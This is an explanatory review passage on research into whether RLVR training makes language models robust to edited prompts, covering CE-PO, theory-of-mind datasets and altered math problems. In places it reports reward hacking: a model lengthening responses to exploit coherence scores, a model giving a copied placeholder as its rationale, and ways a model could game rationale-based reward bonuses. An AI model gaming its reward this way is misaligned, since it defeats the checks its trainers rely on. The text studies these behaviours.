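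Shuffling also has a drawback, because it changes the order of the words but keeps the words themselves. If a model still responds to "leaves" in a scrambled story, the subtraction could remove part of its sensitivity to the word that decides the answer. How much this happens would have to be tested.

Wang and colleagues checked the scores against correctness by having GPT-4o accept or reject 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 371 accepted responses had significantly higher averages on all three scores, with t statistics between 3.15 and 3.55. For groups of this size, those statistics correspond to differences of only about 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a random accepted response would outscore a random rejected one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The check also used no edited prompts.

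An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method, gives stronger grounds for caution. Before this training, Llama-3-8B averaged 43.6% on the paper's four tests. Training it with accuracy and any two of the coherence scores lowered the average to between 27.8% and 32.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, and found that the model had learned to write longer responses. They conclude that the three scores have to be used together. But training on accuracy alone caused no collapse, so a model can evidently exploit the coherence scores when one of the three is missing.

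The paper also contains a mathematical guarantee. In simplified notation, it is

reward after an update ≥ estimated reward − 4γεα² ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here α is the largest change in the model's choice probabilities, ε is the largest advantage left after the nuisance directions are removed, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The bound limits how far the estimate can overstate the true reward after one update. It applies to the CE-PO reward and assumes that this reward is locally insensitive to the nuisance directions, so it guarantees nothing about answers to edited prompts.

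### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The training questions came from four collections, which covered causal reasoning, legal holdings, hard mathematics, and hypothetical "if" clauses. The main tests were BBEHMath (multistep arithmetic), LegalBench (reasoning in legal cases), LogiQA (deductive logic) and CLadder. CLadder consists of yes/no questions about cause and effect, covering associations, the results of interventions, and what would have happened in other circumstances.

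The comparison runs used BERTScore as their reward. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by matching the tokens of one to the most similar tokens of the other, using vectors from the BERT model. A wrong answer that resembles the reference answer can therefore earn much of the reward. For example, "the drawer" resembles "the basket" because they share a word and both name places to keep things. Edits that change the right answer often lead to one that looks much like the old one, so a model can be rewarded for still giving the old answer.

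The results on CLadder for the runs with GRPO were as follows:

| Model | Before training | GRPO with BERTScore | GRPO with CE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking | 34.8% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.0% | 40.7% | 49.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 40.2% | 41.6% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 39.1% | 45.0% |

Training on BERTScore changed each model's score by at most about 2.3 points, with three scores rising and two falling. CE-PO added between 5 and 10 points. With PPO, the gains from CE-PO varied more, from 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B to 14.5 for Qwen3-1.7B.

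Wang and colleagues advertise an average improvement of 5.49 points over baselines and a maximum of 9.58. Averages over the four tests show which baseline these numbers refer to:

| Model | Before training | Better BERTScore run | Better CE-PO run | Gain over starting model | Gain over BERTScore run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.98 | 39.09 | 45.56 | 9.58 | 6.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.25 | 51.99 | 54.34 | 3.09 | 2.35 |
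| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.20 | 42.93 | 45.10 | 2.90 | 2.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.16 | 31.17 | 39.38 | 9.22 | 8.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.55 | 43.83 | 49.36 | 5.81 | 5.53 |

The maximum gain of 9.58 is measured against an untrained model. The average of 5.49 appears to be as well, since the ten CE-PO runs gained a mean of 5.50 over their starting models. The relevant comparison for judging the reward is with the BERTScore runs. For all five models, the better CE-PO run beat the better of the two BERTScore runs, by between 2.2 and 8.2 points.

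### Why the results do not test the headline claim

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, has no experiment that pairs original prompts with lightly edited ones, so it doesn't report an accuracy drop, flip rate or pair accuracy. CLadder comes closest, but it asks counterfactual questions and does not edit prompts. The CLadder results also don't show that training on outcomes made models worse, because scores were about the same before and after training on BERTScore.

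Two of the paper's examples show how CLadder could have provided the missing test. In the first, the alarm rings for 90% of husbands who do not set it and 25% of those who do. In the second, the figures are 42% and 51%. Both prompts ask whether, for husbands who set the alarm, ringing would have been less likely if they had not set it. The right answer is "no" for the first prompt and "yes" for the second, so the two form an answer-changing edit. Wang and colleagues show that, on the first prompt, the version of Qwen3-4B trained with CE-PO answered "no", while the versions trained on BERTScore alone or coherence alone answered "yes". But a model that answered "no" to everything would also have got this prompt right. Counting how often each version got both prompts right, over many such pairs, would have tested the claim directly.

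The judge's grading instructions, printed in the paper, require both a final answer that matches the reference and valid reasoning, with any gap or guess counting as a failure. This would explain why all 25 scores in the full CLadder column are below 50%, even though guessing "yes" or "no" at random should give the right answer about half the time. Many responses with the right final word must have failed on their reasoning or format. The gains from CE-PO could thus come from better rationales, more correct answers or both. They could also come partly from style, since models trained with CE-PO used more words associated with causes and reasoning, and a judge assessing reasoning might favour such words.

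The smaller gains are also uncertain. The paper reports deviations of less than one point for CLadder, but these cover only prediction noise, not data noise. Every percentage in the column is a multiple of 1/440, which suggests a test of at most 440 questions. With 440 questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and an unpaired difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A 5-point gain for a single model is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, and CE-PO beat its BERTScore counterpart on CLadder in nine of ten comparisons, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

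A more serious problem is that BERTScore rewards resemblance, whereas the dispute is about rewards for correct answers. In the ablation closest to RLVR, Wang and colleagues kept the coherence scores but replaced BERTScore with a right-or-wrong judgment from GPT-4o-mini. CE-PO then lost its advantage, with Llama-3-8B averaging 43.0%, slightly below its 43.6% before training. The matching run with BERTScore reached 50.7%.

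The power mean may be part of the reason, though the paper does not test this explanation. If the verdict is 0, even perfect coherence scores give a reward of only 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. A correct answer gets at least 0.7⁵, or 0.17, so coherence hardly matters in a group that contains both right and wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, though, GRPO divides the tiny differences in reward by their tiny standard deviation, which produces full-sized advantages that depend on coherence alone. If a model solves 7% of the problems, as Llama-3-8B did on BBEHMath before training, more than half of all groups of eight responses will contain no correct answer.

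A reward for correctness can improve causal reasoning. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu et al., 2026) found that RLVR improved particular causal reasoning skills, with larger gains on more complex questions, but only in models that were already competent enough. The flat CLadder scores after training on BERTScore may therefore be due more to BERTScore, or to the models being small, than to rewarding outcomes.

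### Whether RLVR makes the rationale matter

Wang and colleagues also complain that models give reasoning that does not support their answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) used two measures to test a version of this complaint for training that rewards correct answers.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is about whether the model uses its rationale. The experimenters cut the rationale off after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. If p(k) is the probability of its final answer after the first k of T tokens, then

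CIR = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose a model gives "the drawer" a probability of 0.5 during the first half of its rationale and 0.95 during the second half. The divergence between 0.5 and 0.95 is 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the CIR is about 0.10. If the probability is 0.95 from the first token onwards, the CIR is zero, because the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

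Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another model can use the rationale to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the rationale and have GPT-4o-mini answer twice, once with the question and once from the rationale alone. SR is how often the two answers match. They call this measure permissive because a rationale can pass without containing every necessary step.

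They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks, such as puzzles, matrix operations and geometry, using 20,000 examples for each. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with a higher CIR or SR tended to finish with a higher value too. Tasks with larger accuracy gains tended to have larger SR gains (rank correlation 0.57), but not clearly larger CIR gains (0.17, not significant). The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

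In some cases the rationale contained no reasoning. After training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, a Llama model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from the prompt's format example and gave it as its rationale. The reward depended only on the answer's accuracy, so it did not penalize this.

Yu and colleagues trained another set of models to answer directly, to test whether such rationales helped. Compared with these models, the ones that wrote rationales were an average of 5 points less accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on the remaining tasks. RLVR thus seems to preserve useful reasoning mainly where a model needs it to earn the reward.

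However, a model with a low CIR is not necessarily brittle. It may work out where Ana thinks the keys are before it writes its first word, and still answer correctly after every edit of the story. Yu and colleagues changed the rationale but not the facts in the prompt, so their results support the complaint about rationales but do not show that answers become less stable.

High scores do not guarantee sound reasoning either. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They illustrate the improvement with the problem of finding the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model wrongly described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). That triangle also has an area of 4.5, so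 the model's answer was correct and would have earned the full reward.

A light edit might not expose this mistake. If the 3 in the problem becomes a 4, the correct area is 8. The same faulty method gives a triangle with a base of 8 and a height of 2, whose area is also 8. A model can therefore answer both the original and the edited problem correctly with faulty reasoning.

### Evidence that RLVR strengthens the link

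Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about RLVR. In their ideal structure, the answer depends on the reasoning steps and not directly on biasing remarks in the prompt. They tested for this structure with two interventions. One replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning. The other kept the reasoning fixed and added a remark to the prompt such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong.

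DeepSeek-R1 produces a long stretch of thinking before it writes out its steps. Replacing the thinking had little effect, but replacing the written steps significantly lowered accuracy on all six tasks. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition and from 80.7% to 74.0% on LogiQA. For GPT-4, random reasoning had a significant effect on only two of six tasks, although it lowered accuracy on multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0%. Fu and colleagues also report that the causal structure improved steadily during RLVR, but not in models trained by SFT on the outputs of stronger models.

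These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because cutting a rationale short is a different intervention from replacing it with nonsense. A model may be able to answer correctly without its rationale, which gives a CIR of zero, and still follow random steps to a wrong answer when given them. Fu and colleagues count such errors as evidence that the model reasons causally. For a user, a model that detected the nonsense and still answered correctly would be more robust.

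The wrong remark is closer to a light edit because it leaves the correct answer unchanged. It lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by at most 1.8 points on any task, and GPT-4's by 17.2 points on addition but no more than 1.5 on the other tasks. However, the experimenters kept the original reasoning in place, so a model could resist the remark by taking the answer from steps it wrote before the remark was added. In ordinary use, the remark would be present from the start and could influence the reasoning. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 also differ in far more than RLVR, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

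### Remedies for rationales that do not matter

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before RLVR. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had fallen close to zero, collected worked rationales from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained the starting model to reproduce the rationales but not the final answers. Without this step, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 rationales, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65. Even two or eight rationales helped. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without fine-tuning and finished at roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of rationales. The gain in accuracy might not come from a stronger link between rationale and answer, because o3-mini's rationales also show how to solve the tasks.

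Their second remedy needs no outside rationales. It adds CIR or SR to the reward:

reward = correctness + β × CIR, or reward = correctness + α × SR

With weights of 1, both measures rose and accuracy stayed about the same as under RLVR alone. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other. Unlike CE-PO, this method kept a rule-based answer check as its base reward, so it allows a cleaner comparison with an accuracy-only reward.

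A model could exploit both bonuses. Because the bonus is simply added, a response can earn it with a wrong answer. A model could also raise its SR by copying the question into the rationale, which would let the verifier solve the problem from scratch. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before computing SR. The score still rose, so most of the worry seems unfounded. They did not try the equivalent check on edited prompts, where a model would have to change both its rationale and its answer. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) includes both robustness to counterfactual changes and the validity of the reasoning process in the reward itself.

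The added terms did not reliably help on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded. They reward a model for writing a clear rationale and using it, but they contain no information about how to solve the problem.

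## Stories about beliefs and attitudes with one decisive word changed

Zhong and colleagues ran a kind of test missing from the work on CE-PO. They trained one model by SFT and another by RLVR on the same questions about what story characters think and feel. They then changed a decisive word in the test stories, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed too. The RLVR model was much less brittle than the SFT model, although its accuracy still fell further than the starting model's.

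### The stories and the edits

*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), one of the two datasets, uses stories in which one character moves an object and another may or may not see it happen. In a simplified example, Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. They both notice a rubber duck in a bucket. Amy, who is considerate, moves it to her backpack to keep it away from him, without knowing that he is watching. The questions ask where Sam thinks the duck is, how accessible it has become, and how he would feel about what Amy did. Some ask what one character thinks another believes, such as whether Sam thinks that Amy thinks the duck is still in the bucket.

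Sam's attitude should be negative, because he loves the duck and sees Amy take it away. He can't know that she means well. But a model could learn the shortcut that people approve of whatever a considerate character does. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues randomly made some movers wrong about the observer's tastes, so that a kind intention sometimes leads to an unwelcome act.

Changing "loves" to "hates" in the first sentence should make Sam's attitude positive, but it does not affect where he thinks the duck is. An edit meant to change the answer to the location question has to alter something else, such as whether he saw Amy move the duck.

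The other dataset, *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), consists of conversations between two characters with different goals and personalities, both played by language models. Before each line of dialogue, the model wrote a thought that the other character could not see, beginning with words like "I feel" or "I think that she wants". Each question asks what a character was thinking at a particular point. The right option is the thought from that point, and the three wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points. An edit that changes the answer is harder to make here, because the new wording has to make one of the wrong options correct, unless the editor also rewrites the options.

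Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5 both to rewrite the stories and to validate the results, so if GPT-5 misinterpreted a story, its validation could have missed the resulting error. The only human check they describe was an inspection of the RLVR model's errors after the test.

### How they trained the models

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training sets contained about 2,800 questions from OpenToM and 2,500 new ones in the style of ToMATO. RLVR used GRPO with eight responses to each question. A response earned 1 point for putting its rationale and answer between the required tags and 1 point for the right answer. The reward had no term for stability, and training included no pairs of original and edited stories.

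The SFT model learned from the same right answers but wrote no rationale.

### What the edits did to accuracy

The last column of this table gives the range of conditional flip consistency that the two averages allow.

| Dataset | Model | Originals | Edits | Accuracy drop | Possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | Starting model | 45.00% | 46.00% | −1.00 | 0–100% |
| OpenToM | SFT | 83.14% | 66.00% | 17.14 | 59.1–79.4% |
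| OpenToM | RLVR | 89.14% | 81.24% | 7.90 | 79.0–91.1% |
| ToMATO | Starting model | 69.00% | 68.00% | 1.00 | 53.6–98.6% |
| ToMATO | SFT | 87.92% | 73.80% | 14.12 | 70.2–83.9% |
| ToMATO | RLVR | 90.00% | 85.33% | 4.67 | 83.7–94.8% |

On OpenToM, the edits reduced accuracy less than half as much after RLVR as after SFT, and on ToMATO a third as much. The starting model's accuracy fell even less on both, but the RLVR model was more accurate on the edited stories, by 35 points on OpenToM and 17 on ToMATO. Comparing only the drops would favor the starting model, even though it got more than half of the OpenToM questions wrong.

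RLVR's gains carried over to the edits better than SFT's. On OpenToM, RLVR added 44 points on the originals and 35 on the edits, whereas SFT added 38 and 20. On ToMATO, RLVR added 21 and 17, whereas SFT added 19 and 6, losing most of its gain when the decisive words changed.

The starting model's stability on OpenToM is little evidence of robustness because the model was close to guessing on many questions, and edits don't lower the accuracy of guessing. It scored about 50% on yes/no questions about whether the object was still in its initial location and 36% on attitude questions, which have three possible answers. On ToMATO, however, it scored 69% where guessing would give 25%, so its accuracy could have fallen much further than the one point it lost.

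### Whether the consistency figures settle the ranking

The consistency figures that Zhong and colleagues report are the lower ends of the ranges in the table. For example, their 78.95% for RLVR on OpenToM is (0.8914 + 0.8124 − 1) ÷ 0.8914. The figures can be calculated from the accuracies alone, so they add no further evidence.

Even so, the ranges for SFT and RLVR overlap by less than half a point on each dataset. The two models could be equally consistent only if SFT almost never got an edit right after missing its original, and RLVR almost never missed both versions of a story. That is unlikely, since a story that is hard in one version will often be hard in the other.

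The RLVR model had higher pair accuracy than the SFT model on both datasets. It must have answered both versions correctly for at least 70.4% of the OpenToM pairs, while the SFT model can have done so for at most 66.0%. On ToMATO, RLVR's minimum is 75.3% and SFT's maximum is 73.8%. The starting model's pair accuracy was at most 45% on OpenToM and 68% on ToMATO, so RLVR beat it too. The possible ranges for conditional flip consistency are too wide to show whether the starting model's was higher or lower than RLVR's.

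These limits assume that both averages come from the same pairs, which is uncertain. SFT and RLVR have the same accuracies on the originals as on the full test sets. The starting model scores 45.00% on the originals against 46.43% on the full set for OpenToM, and 69.00% against 67.50% for ToMATO, so the edits may cover only some of the test questions. If the trained models' accuracies on the matching originals also differed by 1.5 points from the full-test figures, the limits on consistency would move by less than two points. The ranges would then overlap a little more, but RLVR would still very probably be ahead.

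### How much of the drop comes from the edits themselves

As explained in the section on measurement, ambiguous edits lower an accurate model's score more than an inaccurate one's, and Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the RLVR model's remaining errors to such edits. If the answer key were wrong for 8.9% of the OpenToM edits, and wrong answers never happened to match it, a perfectly stable model's score would fall from 89.14% to 81.24%, as the RLVR model's did. The same error rate would account for only 7.4 of the 17.1 points the SFT model lost. On ToMATO, an error rate of 5.2% would explain all of the RLVR model's drop but only a third of the SFT model's.

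Error rates of this size are plausible because the edited stories can be ambiguous. If Sam hates rubber ducks, he might be pleased that Amy took one away, or he might not care. A model that answers "neutral" has arguably understood the story, but would be marked wrong if the answer key had "positive". RLVR's drop is therefore weak evidence that it made the model brittle, but SFT's drop is too large for this ambiguity to explain.

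Unfamiliar text may explain another part of the SFT model's drop. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 move the OpenToM stories from a household to a hospital, a museum and an airport while keeping the logic intact. These rewrites change much more text than a light edit does, but they should preserve the answers. The SFT model's score fell from 83.14% to an average of 75.99%, and the RLVR model's from 89.14% to 88.22%. Since the SFT model lost about seven points with the decisive facts unchanged, its larger drop when edits change the answer need not come entirely from ignoring the changed word.

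The result also makes it less likely that RLVR succeeded on answer-changing edits by training the model to change its answer whenever a story looked unusual. Such a model would have done badly when the setting changed but the answers stayed the same.

### The part played by written reasoning

The RLVR model's greater stability could come from reinforcement learning, its written rationale, or both. Zhong and colleagues also used RLVR to train a version that answers without a rationale, which would help separate these explanations, but they didn't test it on the edited stories. On the unedited tests, this version was slightly to moderately less accurate than the SFT model, scoring 78.71% on OpenToM and 87.09% on ToMATO.

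The difference was greatest on attitude questions, where a change from "like" to "dislike" matters most. RLVR without a rationale scored 36% on them, the same as the starting model. SFT reached 65% and RLVR with a rationale 76%. The rationale probably also accounts for much of the stability under edits, although this needs a direct test.

The experiment also has no SFT model trained on written rationales, because people or a stronger model would have had to write them. Leaving it out is sensible for comparing costs, but if such a model proved just as stable, a developer who already had good rationales would have no reason to prefer RLVR for robustness.

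In a small study, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) isolated the effect of writing before answering by testing Claude with its thinking switched on and off. They wrote new versions of classic psychological tests, with changes that people find trivial but that had caused an older model, GPT-3, to fail. Over the 14 questions, Claude averaged 0.71 out of 1 with thinking and 0.50 without.

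In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself, explaining that Jake had packed the box. The researchers gave it half marks.

With or without thinking, Claude scored zero on four of the 14 questions. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini also scored zero on two of those four. In one story that all four models failed, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and gave the usual answer, that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers think the models miss a difference that is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

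They think reasoning models are more robust at finding solutions but do not have a fundamentally new ability to reason about minds. But their most controlled comparison concerns what a model writes before answering, so it provides little evidence about how RLVR changed the model. Fourteen questions are also too few for a precise estimate.

Two further checks by Zhong and colleagues suggest that the RLVR model's rationales contain useful information. They removed the final answers from the rationales and gave the rest to the starting model with the questions. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO. Yu and colleagues' sufficiency test also has another model use the rationale, but it scores matching answers rather than correct ones. Even with the rationales, the starting model did worse than the RLVR model, which scored about 90% on both datasets.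 In about 15% of the RLVR model's errors, the rationale was correct but the model picked the wrong option.

The second check used attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. Three doctoral students marked the sentences that decided the answers to 100 questions. In 89% of cases, the three sentences the RLVR model attended to most included all the decisive ones. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on the real causes. But without the same count for the starting model and SFT, we cannot tell how much RLVR contributed. A model can also attend to a sentence without using it correctly, so the edits are a better test because they change the sentence and check the answer.

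### Training on data with shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues audited eight datasets for shortcuts, and four passed, including OpenToM and ToMATO. They showed a language model a sample of questions and answers from each dataset and asked it to suggest simple rules for answering. They then turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A dataset failed if any rule beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. It could also fail if surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted too well whether the option was right.

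Hi-ToM failed because of the rule about the outermost character described earlier. In FANToM, a dataset of conversations, some questions have two options, and the right one is always the one without the words "does not provide". In ExploreToM, the answer to a question about rooms is almost always the only room in the story or the one the story emphasizes. For questions about containers, the last container mentioned is the right answer 72% of the time. Together, these two rules correctly answer 87% of ExploreToM's questions.

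Some rules that the audit counts as shortcuts are good reasons for an answer. In the dataset ToMi, for instance, the last container mentioned is always the answer to questions about where an object "really" is. Anyone would answer this way, and the rule would still work after an edit that moved the object elsewhere. Such questions don't test whether a model understands beliefs, but learning to answer them need not make it brittle. The last-container rule in ExploreToM is more dangerous, because it gives the wrong answer whenever a character misses the final move.

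A dataset can also pass the audit and still contain shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues report that a baseline using only word overlap scores between 32% and 41% on ToMATO's questions about beliefs, intentions and desires. This is clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing, but within the audit's 20-point margin.

To see what shortcuts do, Zhong and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM as well. The first section gave the main results for the larger model, and the full set shows how little the method or the size of the model mattered:

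| Training | ExploreToM: 3B | ExploreToM: 7B | Hi-ToM: 3B | Hi-ToM: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 62.0% | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| SFT | 96.4% | 95.8% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| RLVR with rationale | 93.2% | 94.3% | 31.3% | 35.3% |
| RLVR without rationale | 95.8% | 96.1% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

All six trained models scored above 93% on ExploreToM but below the starting model on Hi-ToM. The rationales also got worse. A language model rated the logical consistency of the starting model's rationales on ExploreToM at 4.5 out of 10, and that of the RLVR model's rationales at 1.0.

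Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found a similar pattern with the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Training on ExploreToM raised accuracy on that benchmark from 57.5% to 85.1%, but lowered it from 44.4% to 37.1% on Hi-ToM and from 27.0% to 14.5% on FANToM. Accuracy fell on these two benchmarks even though the researchers had chosen the training questions so that 70% required reasoning about beliefs.

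On OpenToM, however, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 60.0%, so the model had not lost a general ability to track characters' beliefs. It may have learned rules from ExploreToM that give wrong answers on Hi-ToM and FANToM but do little harm on OpenToM.

Another of their models, trained on FANToM, reached 91.5% on yes/no questions about who held a false belief. The training did not improve its score when they gave it the same kind of conversation and asked for a list of everyone who knew a fact. It scored 40.9% on those questions, compared with 43.0% before training.

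### Whether the data or the training method is to blame

Zhong and colleagues blame the data, and the best evidence for this is that the same reward had the opposite effect on cleaner data. After RLVR on OpenToM, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO. After SFT on OpenToM, accuracy was 63.5% on ExploreToM and 56.8% on ToMATO.

The conclusion is convincing for the choice between SFT and RLVR on ExploreToM. But both methods learn only from right answers, so the experiment cannot rule out that a reward with a term for reasoning or stability would have kept the models from learning the shortcuts. OpenToM and ExploreToM also differ in their questions and in how their stories are written, not only in their shortcuts. A better experiment would remove from ExploreToM the questions that simple rules can answer, train again on the rest and compare both models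 on edited stories. The models trained on ExploreToM were not tested on stories with a decisive word changed, so their brittleness to light edits is inferred from their poor results on other datasets.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, reached a different conclusion about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 questions in the style of Hi-ToM and 1,200 from ExploreToM. The standard 7-billion-parameter model scored higher after SFT than after reinforcement learning on all five tests. On Hi-ToM, it scored 52.2% before training, 83.3% after reinforcement learning and 87.3% after SFT. On ToMi, which was not in the training data, the scores were 54.7%, 74.0% and 80.9%.

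Unlike the models trained only on ExploreToM, these models improved on every test. Their improvement on Hi-ToM is not surprising, since they had trained on similar questions. ToMi was not in the training data, but it also consists of templated stories and failed the audit, so some of the same rules could have helped. Lu and colleagues suspect that models can answer such questions without tracking anyone's beliefs. In their smaller models, reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the rationale. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%.

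Zhong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the datasets, and their own results on ExploreToM support this, since SFT also came out slightly ahead of RLVR with a rationale there. But the two teams also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Zhong and colleagues report a rate 20 times higher for RLVR than for SFT, while Lu and colleagues report one 20 times higher for SFT than for RLVR. On each team's main tests, the method with the higher rate did better. The rates cannot fully explain the disagreement if SFT also had the lower rate when it won on ExploreToM, but neither team shows that its ranking would hold after an equally thorough search for each method's best settings.

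Lu and colleagues tested models on ExploreToM's stories both in their bare form and as fuller narratives with added description, which allows one comparison of stability. The added description should not change the answers, although it is far from a light edit. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 17 points after reinforcement learning and 18 after SFT, while the starting model lost 14. When Zhong and colleagues trained models on OpenToM and changed the settings of its stories, the models lost about one point after RLVR and seven after SFT. RLVR's advantage in stability, like its advantage in accuracy, may therefore depend on training data in which shortcuts do not work.

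## Logic, mathematics and coding tasks edited so that the familiar answer is wrong

A model can learn whether Sam loves or hates rubber ducks only from the story. But its training data contain the standard rules and methods of mathematics and programming, and often the test problems themselves. An edit can therefore make a familiar answer wrong, and a model that relies on its training rather than the edited text will give that answer anyway.

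### A known rule replaced by a contrary one

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH collection, using GRPO and a reward for correct final answers. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro find a rule that the solution to each ordinary MATH problem depends on, write a contrary rule into the problem and work out the new answer. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.80% of the ordinary problems and 41.20% of the altered ones. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 64.20% to 36.00%.

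In one altered problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the task is to evaluate (3x − 2) ÷ (x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new order, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, got −2 for the numerator and answered 1. Another problem changes the rule for counting the divisors of a number. For 12 = 2² × 3¹, the usual rule adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The altered rule adds the results instead, which gives 5, but the model multiplied them and answered 6.

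Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they have memorized instead of reasoning from the new rule. Both errors fit that description, but some of the items are questionable. In ordinary notation 3x is a single term, so someone who accepted the new order of operations might still calculate 3x first. A third example defines speed as time divided by distance. For a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours, the answer key gives 1/60 km/h, but the unit under the new formula should be hours per kilometre. Three doctoral students checked 50 items and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, but these criteria don't cover whether the answer key is right. If roughly 5 to 7% of the items were faulty, that would still explain only a small part of the falls of 34 and 28 points.

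### Why the fall cannot be charged to the reward

Neither the starting models nor any SFT model was tested on the altered problems, so there is no baseline for judging whether training helped or harmed accuracy on them. Training had raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the official MATH test only from 68.80% to 74.04%. If the starting model would have solved 38% of the altered problems, its own accuracy would have fallen by about 31 points, and training would have improved both scores. If it would have solved 60%, training seriously harmed accuracy on the altered problems.

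Chen and colleagues trained SFT models for another part of the paper. On the MATH test, the larger model scored 23.60% after SFT on answers alone and 42.00% after SFT on worked solutions from a stronger model, both far below its starting score. These models would have been a poor comparison for the reinforcement-trained one because their accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

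Another of the paper's tests includes the starting models, but it uses unfamiliar problems instead of edited ones. Chen and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five sets of 80 others, ranging from similar to the training problems to very different from them. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.25 points higher than its starting model on the most similar set and 2.5 points lower on the most different. The smaller model scored 2.25 points higher and 3.75 points lower on the same sets. The losses amount to two or three problems out of 80, which is too few to establish that training did any harm.

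### Simple and hard edits of the same problem

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH and recruited 12 doctoral students to edit each one in two ways, with as few changes as possible. A simple edit changes the answer but leaves the original method valid. A hard edit also makes the original method fail.

In the example below, the original and the hard edit come from the benchmark, and the simple edit is invented to match.

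| Version | Question | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit at a round table and three give a presentation. What is the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats? | 10 such groups out of 120 | 1/12 |
| Simple edit | The same question with twelve people | 12 such groups out of 220 | 3/55 |
| Hard edit | Ten people again, but the three present in a set order. What is the chance that the first sits next to the second, and the second next to the third? | 20 such orders out of 720 | 1/36 |

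In the hard edit, the second presenter has to sit between the other two. The second presenter has 10 possible positions and the others can be placed in 2 ways, giving 20 orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted that all three must sit together but overlooked who has to be in the middle, and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to falling back on the original problem in this way.

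The scores date from early 2025 and cover 18 models, of which these are a selection:

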